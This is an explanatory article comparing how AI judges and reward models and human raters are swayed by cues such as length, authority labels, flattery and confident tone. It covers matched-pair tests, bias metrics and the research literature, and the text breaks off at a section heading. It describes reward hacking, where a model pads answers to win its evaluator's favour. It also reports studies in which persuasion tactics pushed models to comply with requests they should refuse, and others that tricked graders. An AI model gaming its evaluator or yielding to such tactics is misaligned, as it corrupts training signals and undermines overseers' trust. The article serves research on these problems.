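# How easily AI judges and reward models are swayed by persuasive content, compared with human raters

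## How AI judges and reward models score answers, and how to tell when one is swayed

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text and then goes through a second round of training that rewards good answers. In the early 2020s, the judges of those answers were mostly people, whom laboratories paid to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Other models now do much of this work, and models also judge answers for many chatbot rankings.

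Human raters can be swayed by things other than an answer's merit, including length, polish, flattery, an air of authority and skilled arguments for wrong conclusions. Whether AI judges and reward models respond to the same things, in the same direction and about as strongly, is an empirical question. It matters in practice because a model in training drifts towards whatever its evaluator rewards. If the evaluator favours padded answers, the model learns to pad, which is an example of reward hacking.

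An *AI judge* is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. A *reward model* is trained on preference labels, which are records of which of two answers a rater preferred, to give any answer a single number. Developers then use that number as a training signal. "Machine evaluator" covers both, and a "human rater" is a person paid or asked to score or compare AI answers.

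### How a judge and a reward model work

An AI judge needs only a prompt, with no special training. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, split that prompt into an instruction *I*, a question *Q* and a response *R*. The judge either scores one response, LLM(*I*, *Q*, *R*), or chooses between two, LLM(*I*, *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂). Without a reference answer, a single score is known to shift easily with context, so they used the pairwise form for ten of their twelve tests.

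Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a typical short prompt in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The model receives a user's query and two responses, and has to judge which response is better. It must answer "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie" in a fixed format that a program can read, then briefly justify its choice. Because the verdict comes first, the model composes its reasons after the decision unless it reasons privately beforehand.

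Developers who want a finer signal add a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where *s* is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* on criterion *c*ₖ, and *w*ₖ is that criterion's weight. *SIGMA* (2026), a method in which a model trains on its own verdicts, shows how this works in practice. The judge gets one separate call for each criterion. Each call contains the task, the answer and that single criterion, along with an instruction to ignore every other quality of the response. The judge reasons briefly and then returns yes or no, and the reward is the mean of the verdicts, so an answer that meets six of eight criteria earns 0.75. Because the calls share no context, a good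 impression on one criterion cannot carry over to the next. A rubric is still a piece of text in a prompt, though, and Shan and Shao warn that its wording, formatting and output layout can all affect the scores.

A reward model takes no instruction. It maps a question and a response to a number, *W*(*Q*, *R*), and the number has meaning only in comparison with other numbers from the same model. The link to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

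$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q)=\sigma\big(W(Q,R_1)-W(Q,R_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two answers score the same, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the preferred one. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. During training, developers show the model many labelled pairs and adjust it so that the formula gives a high probability to the answer the rater chose. The reward model's notion of quality comes from those labels and from the language model it started as, and it gives no reasons for its scores. If winning answers tended to share some feature, the model can end up scoring answers higher for that feature alone.

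### How much of the training signal comes from machines

To create preference data for the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers to about 367,000 prompts (378,000 for the larger model) on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The institute also trained reward models on preference data. A reward model trained on ratings like these learns to predict which answers another AI model would rate higher.

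For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute built 200,000 preference pairs without comparing the answers. For each prompt, it took one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, and labelled the strong model's answer as better. The last stage of training used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat. Programs can check sums and run code, but an AI judge supplied the reward for prompts with no checkable answer. Staff also reviewed candidate versions by hand, using a set of questions they call "vibe tests".

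DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has gone further in reducing the need for human labelling. Tasks with no checkable answer traditionally relied on a reward model, which took a great deal of human labelling to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead has the model in training grade answers against rubrics, and training improves its grading and its answering together, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek calls the grader a generative reward model, but it writes out a judgment, so it is an AI judge in the vocabulary above. DeepSeek also describes the resulting scoring as highly robust, a claim that can be checked with the tests described below.

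People increasingly write the grading criteria rather than apply them. In a training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had written about 3,000 yes-or-no criteria for 402 prompts, an average of 7.44 per prompt. A small Google model then did all the grading for fifty training steps, at a total cost of about $12.

People also still produce some large preference collections, which are used to train reward models and as answer keys for testing judges. Companies that keep their methods secret may buy human labels in bulk. But where the methods are public, as at these two laboratories, machines supply most of the signal on open-ended tasks.

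### Swayed, mistaken, or rightly convinced

An evaluator is *swayed* when a feature unrelated to the quality it is judging changes its verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. Ideally, a verdict depends only on how well each answer does the task, but it may also depend on irrelevant features of the answer, such as tone or layout, and on the context around it, such as a remark that most people preferred that answer. An evaluator is biased if its verdict changes systematically when these things change but quality does not.

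That definition leaves out plain mistakes. For example, a judge might prefer an answer that says the square root of 36 is 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". The judge has misjudged the answer's quality, and stripping out style would not help. Zhou and colleagues reasonably object that earlier work counted such failures as bias. A judge may make many mistakes and still be hard to sway, or make few and be easily swayed.

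The definition also excludes cases where good reasons persuade the evaluator. A longer answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the shorter one lacks, and an evaluator that prefers it for that reason is right to do so. Similarly, a real citation to a relevant source is evidence. An invented citation adds no support, but an evaluator that can't tell it from a real one isn't obviously wrong to give it some weight.

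Whether a feature improves an answer can depend on the context. Numbered lists help a reader who is following a recipe but get in the way of an argument, and technical vocabulary suits a specialist. Most studies settle this by asking people and treating the majority view as the standard for what the feature is worth. This is a sensible way to test whether machines resemble people, but a machine can match the standard perfectly by being swayed by the same flattery that sways people.

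### Why correlation misleads, and what a matched pair does

Comparing the scores of long and short answers can't establish that a reward model has a length bias, because long answers also differ in other ways, some of which are improvements. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *RATE* with an attribute irrelevant to quality, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. A simple comparison of averages then made the reward model appear to penalize reviews for beginning with a vowel, when it was penalizing the typing errors.

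The remedy is the *matched pair*, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature being tested. In practice, a language model writes the second version, following an instruction such as "make this answer longer and change nothing else". But the model changes other things anyway. One of the misspelt reviews scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with the rewrite would wrongly attribute the two-point increase to the first letter.

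Reber and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite the text a second time, back to its original condition (here, beginning with a vowel), and compare the two rewritten versions. The twice-rewritten review also scored −5.6, so the difference was zero, which is correct. The side effects of rewriting cancel because the model has rewritten both versions. When the researchers applied this method to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in the simple averages, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement.

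The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature being tested. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model that lengthens an answer tends to add content and one that shortens it tends to remove content. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who use the double rewrite, illustrate their length test with a one-line answer on the benefits of exercise. The lengthened version is clumsy and wordy, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, none of which is in the short version, so a judge would have at least some reason to prefer it. Matched pairs are much better than correlations, but their value still depends on the quality of the rewriting.

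Zhou and colleagues instead start from two answers that human raters judged unequal in quality, then add the feature to the worse one and remove it from the better one. They have a strong model re-judge the altered pairs and keep only those where it still agrees with the original human preference. This guards against rewrites that changed which answer was better. It probably also discards some pairs where the strong model was swayed, which would make judges like it look harder to sway than they are.

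### Four measures

The test uses *N* matched pairs, each with a plain version *R* and a version *R*′ that has the added feature. For a reward model, the score difference for pair *i* is Δ*s*ᵢ = *W*(*Q*ᵢ, *R*′ᵢ) − *W*(*Q*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ). An AI judge that picks a winner has no Δ*s*, so for a judge "Δ*s*ᵢ > 0" means "the judge picked *R*′". The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

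*Skew* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with the feature:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(\Delta s_i>0).$$

*Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator disagrees with the human majority, where *h*ᵢ is 1 if most raters preferred *R*′ᵢ and 0 if they did not:

$$\text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbb 1(\Delta s_i>0)-h_i\big|.$$

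The *average score shift* is the mean of the differences themselves:

$$\text{Shift}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta s_i.$$

A reward model could prefer the ornate version by a small margin in 90% of pairs or by a large margin in 55%, and only the shift in score shows the difference. The size of the shift matters because training uses the scores themselves. But each reward model has its own scale. On Zhou and colleagues' pairs, one model scored the better answer 4.36 points above the worse on average and another scored it 9.15 points above, but that doesn't mean the second was twice as sure. Reber and colleagues convert shifts into standard deviations before comparing models.

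The *reversal rate* is the share of cases in which a judge changes its verdict after the presentation of an answer changes. With *y*ᵢ as the verdict before and *ŷ*ᵢ as the verdict after,

$$\text{Reversal}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(y_i\neq \hat y_i).$$

Ye and colleagues report one minus the reversal rate, which they call the robustness rate. The reversal rate is cheap to measure because it needs no human raters, but it can mislead because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. On a set of closely matched answers, the six judges that Ye and colleagues tested contradicted themselves in 7.5% to 14.4% of cases when given the identical prompt twice. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, reversed 18.2% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, only slightly more than the 14.4% it reversed with nothing changed. The older ChatGPT reversed 43.4%,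 compared with 9.4% when nothing changed, so the order of the answers had a real effect on its verdicts.

The direction of the reversals helps separate the two. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 pairs after the change and from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of about 2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118.

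Skew and miscalibration are easy to confuse, but a comparison needs both because the same gap in skew can occur with very different rates of disagreement. Suppose that in 100 matched pairs a judge picks the ornate version 60 times and the human majority picks it 45 times. The gap in skew is 15 points. If both pick the ornate version in *k* pairs, the judge alone picks it in 60 − *k* and the human majority alone in 45 − *k*, so they disagree on 105 − 2*k* pairs. Miscalibration is lowest, at 15%, when the judge picks the ornate version in every pair where the human majority does, which makes *k* 45. It is highest, at 95%, when *k* is 5, the smallest overlap possible because 60 and 45 add up to 5 more than the 100 pairs. If the two sets of choices were independent, the expected *k* would be 27 and the expected miscalibration 51%.

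A judge could have a modest skew gap and still disagree with people about nearly every pair. Even a gap of zero would mean only that the judge and people favor the feature equally often.

### The standard list of what has been tested

Ye and colleagues named their test suite CALM, and its twelve entries have become the usual catalogue of judge biases.

| Bias | What the testers change |
|---|---|
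| Position | Swap the order of the two answers |
| Verbosity | Lengthen an answer without improving it |
| Compassion fade | Replace anonymous labels with the names of known models |
| Bandwagon | State that, say, 90% of people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | Add an irrelevant remark, such as that one answerer loves pasta |
| Fallacy oversight | Put a logical error into the reasoning |
| Authority | Attach an invented citation |
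| Sentiment | Rewrite the answer in an emotional tone |
| Diversity | State the answerer's identity, such as female or refugee |
| Chain of thought | Ask the judge to reason step by step before its verdict |
| Self-enhancement | Have the judge score its own answers |
| Refinement awareness | Reveal that an answer is a revised version |

Some items on the list are not cases of being swayed. Fallacy oversight is the kind of mistake that Zhou and colleagues treat separately, and chain of thought is a change in method that mostly made the judges more accurate. The larger limit is that CALM doesn't compare judges with people. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out human raters to save money and avoid subjectivity, and they measured each judge mainly against itself. CALM can therefore show that judges fall for invented citations, but not whether human raters fall for them less.

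### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of AI judges with people is only fair if both judge the same items. If one study finds that an AI judge prefers ornate answers 60% of the time and another finds that people prefer them 45% of the time, the gap may exist because the ornate answers in the first study were better.

Human raters and AI judges also need the same instructions. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave both the same pairs of answers, which few studies do. But they told the human raters to "pay close attention to the content and formatting" and to write detailed justifications or have their work rejected, while the judge prompt didn't mention formatting. A reward model can't take instructions, and the people whose labels trained it may have followed quite different ones.

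The last baseline is how much people disagree among themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments on each pair and report agreement of between 71.9% (for length) and 85.7% (for vagueness), counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time and would score 75% on this scale, or a little less if some of them answered "tie". On length, and on flattery at 74.1%, the raters therefore agreed hardly more than chance would produce. A majority of three such votes is an unreliable standard for a machine, and some of any machine's miscalibration against it will come from noise in the raters' votes.

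The same figures mean that the average rater disagreed with the majority on about 22% of votes, compared with 39.4% of pairs for reward models. This comparison favors the raters, because each rater's own vote helped form the majority.

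## Three views on whether human persuadability carries over to machines

Researchers disagree about what a fair comparison would find. Some expect machine evaluators to be swayed by the same things as people, because machines learn from people (the *inheritance view*). Others expect machines to have their own weaknesses, which come from the training data and which nobody would guess from studying human raters (the *artefact view*). A third group thinks machines are harder to sway than people, or that developers can make them so (the *robustness view*). Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification, and the same result often fits two of them.

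### The inheritance view

The researchers closest to this view are a group around Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The group includes Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book *Influence* set out a widely used list of persuasion principles. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, described language models as "parahuman", meaning that they are not people but respond to social pressure much as people do. Applied to grading, the argument has four steps:

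1. A language model learns to predict human text. That text is full of people who defer to experts, return favours, stick to commitments and go easy on members of their own group, so a model that predicts it well has picked up those patterns.
2. Developers then train the model on human ratings. Raters reward answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative, which reinforces the same patterns.
3. AI judges and reward models both start out as such models, and a reward model then learns directly from human choices, including choices that a label or a confident tone influenced.
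4. So a cue that moves human raters should move machine evaluators in the same direction, and a psychology textbook is a good place to start when predicting a judge's mistakes.

Meincke and colleagues offer the first two steps as the most plausible explanation, though not a proven one. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for the third in *Label Effects*. In their experiments, people and AI judges both trusted a health answer more when it was labeled as human-written, and they warn that aligning models with human preferences may pass human shortcuts on to the models.

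The best-known evidence is *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which found that classic influence principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on requests that models should refuse, over 126,000 conversations. The models tested reason before they answer, but this did not remove the effect. The rise was smaller than in the team's earlier study of an older model, but that study also used easier requests, so the difference is not a clean measure of progress.

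In an interview for Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), Meincke and Shapiro said that citing a survey of people made the models more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits better with the view that models have absorbed human conformity than with the view that they respond to any large number that looks like agreement. They also found that a model's compliance drops sharply when it detects a persuasion tactic, as often happens with people.

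These experiments have two gaps as evidence about grading. They measured whether a model did what someone asked, but an answer being graded usually contains no request to the judge. They also didn't put people through the same conversations. The comparison with humans relies on older psychological studies, so it can support a claim that persuasion shifts models and people in the same direction, but not a claim about how the sizes of those shifts compare.

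Other work is closer to grading. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven techniques based on Aristotle's division of rhetoric into logic, emotion and credibility. It found that they shift AI judges' scores and that changing the prompt only partly helps. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges.

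*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo and Churina, 2026) provides some evidence from inside the models. It compared the internal activity of three small open models as they processed texts that people trust more or less. The activity differed systematically, and the differences tracked qualities that also matter to human readers online, such as fairness and certainty. Yeo and Churina conclude that models pick up trust cues in pretraining, the first stage of learning from text. But all three models had also been through later training, so the study can't fully separate the two stages. A model that encodes these cues also isn't necessarily swayed by them, since it may encode the fact that readers would trust a text and still give it a low score.

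### The artefact view

Holders of the artefact view accept that machines learn from people. Their claim is that the lesson changes on the way.

Because a reward model learns only from which answer won, it can pick up features that the raters never noticed. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such features in 2,500 pairs from their reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used technical jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time, a very slight preference.

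Suppose a reward model learns exactly that lean and nothing else. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives jargon a bonus *b* for which σ(*b*) = 0.544, so

$$b=\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456}\approx 0.18.$$

If the reward model is tested on matched pairs that differ only in jargon, it scores the version with jargon 0.18 higher every time, so it prefers that version in 100% of pairs. Human raters with the same lean would pick it about 54 times in 100. The model has learned the raters' slight preference accurately, but it applies that preference as a fixed rule because it lacks the variation between people that kept the preference slight.

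A defender of inheritance can reply that this is a human weakness with the noise taken out, and in this toy case that seems right. The reply doesn't work when the direction differs. Averaged over the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the matched pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's. People slightly disliked what the machine liked. (The people who judged the matched pairs were not the ones who labelled the training data, so some of that gap may lie between two groups of humans.)

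The second half of the view is that a judge may favour text that resembles its own characteristic way of writing. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that models tend to prefer model-written text to human-written text, although *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own output. A century of research on persuading people would not have led anyone to look for either preference.

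If the artefact view is right, some cues should sway machines but not people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a possible example, that AI judges mark answers down for expressing uncertainty while people don't. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had people rate the paired versions used to test judges for bias. For pairs that differed in an authority cue, the average ratings ran from 2.96 to 3.04, where 3 means no difference. A judge whose verdict changes on those pairs is responding to something that people, on average, did not count towards quality. However, people who compare two nearly identical texts can spot the added cue and discount it, and they might be swayed by it if they saw only one of the texts.

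The artefact view also predicts that machines will differ from each other. Large language models are trained on much of the same human text, so a bias inherited from that text should be similarly strong in all of them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for long answers varies by model family, and warns that a correction tuned to one provider's models may not work on another's. This is evidence against the inheritance view but doesn't refute it, since each developer also hires its own raters and writes its own instructions for them.

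### The robustness view

The case that machines are harder to sway begins with how unreliable people are.

1. A good deal of the variation in human judgment has nothing to do with what is being judged. People get tired, hungry and bored. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper, cites the finding that the share of favourable parole rulings falls steadily over a session and rebounds after the judges' meal breaks. (Other researchers dispute the cause.)
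2. A model can take each answer in a fresh call, so the thousandth gets the same treatment as the first.
3. A model has no reputation to protect and no colleague to please, and it will not have to face the person it marked down.
4. Whatever bias remains, developers can measure it on thousands of matched pairs and train against it. Nobody can retrain a crowd of raters in the same way.

Some results fit the view that models respond differently from people. *Generative Gap Filling* found that people disagree with each other much more than models do, and that models' answers converged across families, settings and prompts. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that source labels swayed 505 people's ratings of fallacious arguments but left three models' ratings largely stable. They call this kind of bias "primarily a human vulnerability", which is hard to reconcile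 with Sun and colleagues' results on trust.

A rater can be consistent and still biased. A rater's error can be written as *B* + *e*, where *B* is a bias that all raters share and *e* is that rater's own error on the day. Tiredness and differences of mood mostly belong to *e*. Averaging 100 independent raters cuts the typical size of the *e* part to a tenth but leaves *B* unchanged. If a model's *e* is small, a single call tells a developer nearly as much as a hundred calls would. But whether the model is less swayed than people depends on *B*, which agreement among models doesn't measure, because models with the same *B* can agree closely while all being wrong in the same direction.

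The third step is also less certain than it looks. A model has no social standing to protect, but it learned from people who do, and the compliance experiments suggest that it can pick up their habits without sharing their motive. The fourth step is the strongest. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost, and the average gap in skew between machines and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Meincke's position is between two of these views. His newer study found smaller effects, but he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

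### What research on people has to offer

Social scientists usually define persuasion as communication meant to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that it does not involve coercion, and that researchers sort the features of a persuasive message into content, structure and style. Nearly a century of persuasion research has produced several findings that might also apply to machines.

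One view concerns the credibility of the source. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a standard theory of persuasion, people process a message by a central route, where they analyse the argument, or a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as the speaker's status or how they feel about the speaker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this distinction to suggest that models persuade best by the central route and people by the peripheral one. Readers rely on cues most when they can't check the content. Sun and colleagues' summary of the research says that laypeople often judge medical advice by who appears to have written it.

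The theory could apply quite directly to an AI judge, which also meets claims it cannot check. But its knowledge gaps differ from those of human raters. A frontier model knows far more medicine than most raters, but much less about things like whether a user's local pharmacy is open. If the mechanism transfers, a judge should rely on labels and credentials mainly when it lacks the knowledge to assess a claim itself.

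Cialdini's seven principles of influence are authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). Only some of them have an obvious counterpart in grading. An answer can cite an expert or mention that most people agree, and both moves are already in the CALM catalogue, as authority and bandwagon. It can flatter. Commitment and reciprocity, on the other hand, need a history between two parties, and a judge that takes each answer in a fresh call has none. Commitment was one of the two strongest principles in the 2026 compliance study, so the headline figure probably overstates what these principles could do to a judge, quite apart from the difference in task. (Meincke and colleagues caution that the strength of each principle depended heavily on wording.)

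The largest recent body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each conversation used one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 percentage points, against 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and other strategies drawn from persuasion theory were less effective, and two of them, moral reframing and deep canvassing (a listening technique), did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

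Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the claims did not have to be true. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy was a by-product and not the cause of the greater persuasiveness, since telling a model to make things up did not help it persuade.

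*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when comparing AI systems with people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which partners had made things up.

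It is still unclear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only in this last case are people being swayed in the sense used here, because they are responding to the number of arguments rather than their content. If the first explanation is right and the claims are true, a judge that rewards density of claims is judging correctly.

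### Changing an opinion and giving a score

Experiments on persuasion and tests of evaluators measure different quantities. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the effect is

$$\text{Persuasion}=\bar a_{\text{persuaded}}-\bar a_{\text{control}},$$

where *ā* is a group's average agreement afterwards and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The equivalent for an evaluator is the score difference Δ*s* within a matched pair. The first quantity is about what someone thinks of rail nationalisation, and the second is about what an evaluator thinks of a piece of text. The two can come apart. A debate judge may award the win to a speaker without changing her mind, and a reader may absorb a claim from an article that he would rate as badly written.

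The 2026 study cites earlier work in which persuasive effects on people's attitudes did not predict effects on their behaviour, and in which information-dense conversations did less to produce political action. If findings about people's opinions do not reliably carry over to what those same people do, it is optimistic to assume that they carry over to how AI judges and reward models grade.

Most of the recent figures also come from conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average in the 2025 study, while a judge normally reads a finished answer. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a static 200-word message, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message. The 7-point figure is the better guide to how much a text can persuade on its own.

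The duration of persuasion works the other way. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for politics, but a rater's preference goes into the dataset as soon as they click, so a passing impression counts as much as a settled conviction.

In the 2026 experiments, the researchers slowed one AI to human typing speed and limited its messages to human length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by little more than half as much. Packing more information into a conversation therefore seems to raise people's scores as well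 as shift their opinions, though participants who had just changed their minds may have rated everything about their partner more highly.

The other result comes from a reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built for the 2025 study. They trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift a person's opinion, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but it also led to more claims per conversation and slightly fewer accurate ones. A machine evaluator can therefore learn to recognize what persuades people, and in doing so it passes on the human indifference to accuracy. This is about the clearest demonstration of the inheritance mechanism, but this model's labels measured human persuasion directly, whereas ordinary preference labels mix that signal with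 many others.

### Where the views part

Each of the following predictions could turn out false, and most of them separate at least two of the views.

- **Ranking of cues.** If machines inherit human weaknesses, the features that move human raters most should also move machine evaluators most, on the same matched pairs. If the two rankings are unrelated, human findings are a poor guide even where a few cues happen to match.
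- **Cues that work only on machines.** The artefact view requires features that shift machine verdicts well beyond the rate at which judges contradict themselves, while human choices stay near even. It loses much of its force if such features disappear once the pairs are properly matched.
- **Labels.** On the robustness view, a false statement about who wrote a text should move a model less than it moves people who read the same text under the same instructions. A single well-run comparison in which models move as much would count heavily against it.
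- **Machine-written text.** Holders of the artefact view expect judges to favour it more than people do when nobody knows the source. If human raters prefer the same texts by the same margin, then quality, or a taste that people share, is enough to explain the result.
- **False claims.** A judge with human weaknesses should give a false but specific claim about as much credit as a true one, even on subjects that it knows well. A judge that uses what it knows should mark the false claim down.
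- **The source of the labels.** If bias comes mainly from the preference data, two reward models built on the same language model but trained on different labels should differ in what sways them. If it comes mainly from human text, they should be alike, and the bias should already be there before any training on ratings.
- **Progress.** Newer judges should reverse fewer verdicts on an unchanged set of pairs, and a correction for one bias should not make another worse. The robustness view is in trouble if newer models resist only the crude versions of a tactic and still fall for subtle ones.

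## Authority cues, source labels and confident tone

Source labels are among the easiest cues to test because an experimenter can swap them without changing the text. In 2026, two groups tested them on both people and models, with results that seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that labels swayed both people and AI judges, while Nahar and colleagues found that they swayed mainly people. Both groups tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so better models in one study can't explain the conflict.

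### Labels on health answers

Sun and colleagues took 150 health questions that human professionals had answered and asked GPT-4o to write a second answer to each. Experts checked that the two sets were comparable in length, format and relevance. The researchers then showed the answers under both a human label and an AI label, regardless of who wrote them. Forty people read twelve answers each, never the same answer under both labels, and rated them from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I trust this information". Eight models did the same task.

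People gave answers labeled as human an average score of 3.80 and answers labeled as AI 3.67, a gap of 0.13, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The real author had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62. Even when every label was true, people trusted the AI's answers (3.78) more than the professionals' (3.67). The human label read "Human Professionals", so some of the 0.13 gap may reflect respect for expertise rather than for human authorship.

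All eight models moved in the same direction as people, and for most of them the gap was statistically significant. The models also preferred GPT-4o's answers to the professionals', regardless of how the answers were labeled.

To see how the label had its effect, the researchers tracked people's eyes. People looked more at the human label than at the AI label, and they looked more at the answer itself when it carried the AI label. They seem to have taken the human label as a reason to check the answer less than they did under the AI label.

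For models, the nearest equivalent to gaze is attention, the set of weights that determines how much a language model draws on each part of its input when it produces the next word. Sun and colleagues measured it in six open models at the moment of rating. They added up the attention *A* that went to the label and to the answer, divided each by its length *n* in tokens (word pieces), and compared the two:

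$$\text{LogRatio}=\ln\frac{A_{\text{label}}/n_{\text{label}}}{A_{\text{answer}}/n_{\text{answer}}}.$$

The LogRatio was above zero in every model, so label tokens got more attention on average than answer tokens. It was higher for the human label than for the AI label. The answer can still get more attention in total. If a 10-token label gets 10% of the attention and a 200-token answer gets 60%, the answer gets six times as much, but the LogRatio is still about 1.2.

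They also measured how undecided each model was between the five possible ratings, using the entropy

$$E=-\sum_{y=1}^{5}p(y)\ln p(y),$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gives to rating *y*. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.61 when all five ratings are equally likely. It was higher under the AI label.

Sun and colleagues call these measures correlates, not causes, and their control experiment supports this caution. They replaced the label with a meaningless "[TAG]" in the same position. The tag often drew the most attention of the three labels, yet the models' trust ratings stayed close to those for the human label. If attention to the label raised or lowered trust, the tag should have had the largest effect. The control also suggests that the models rated answers lower because of the word "AI" and gave little or no bonus for the word "human".

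### Labels on bad arguments

Nahar and colleagues tested source labels on short comments about news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that because a long-standing fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. The 505 participants each rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. Each participant saw the same label on every comment (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance) or no labels. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, whatever the label. Three models rated the same comments under the same five conditions.

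The table gives average ratings for three of the five conditions.

| Rated by | Comments | No label | "Human" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Fallacious | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 |
| People | Sound | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fallacious | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sound | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fallacious | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sound | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 |
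| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fallacious | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sound | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

People rated fallacious comments 1.47 points below sound ones when the comments had no label, but only 0.42 points below when they believed a human had written them. The label "Human with AI assistance" had the same effect (fallacious comments were rated 3.37), but "AI with human assistance" did not (2.59). In their written explanations, participants took the first label to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas and the second to mean the reverse. People in the two groups whose label put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which is consistent with them checking less.

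### Whether the two results conflict

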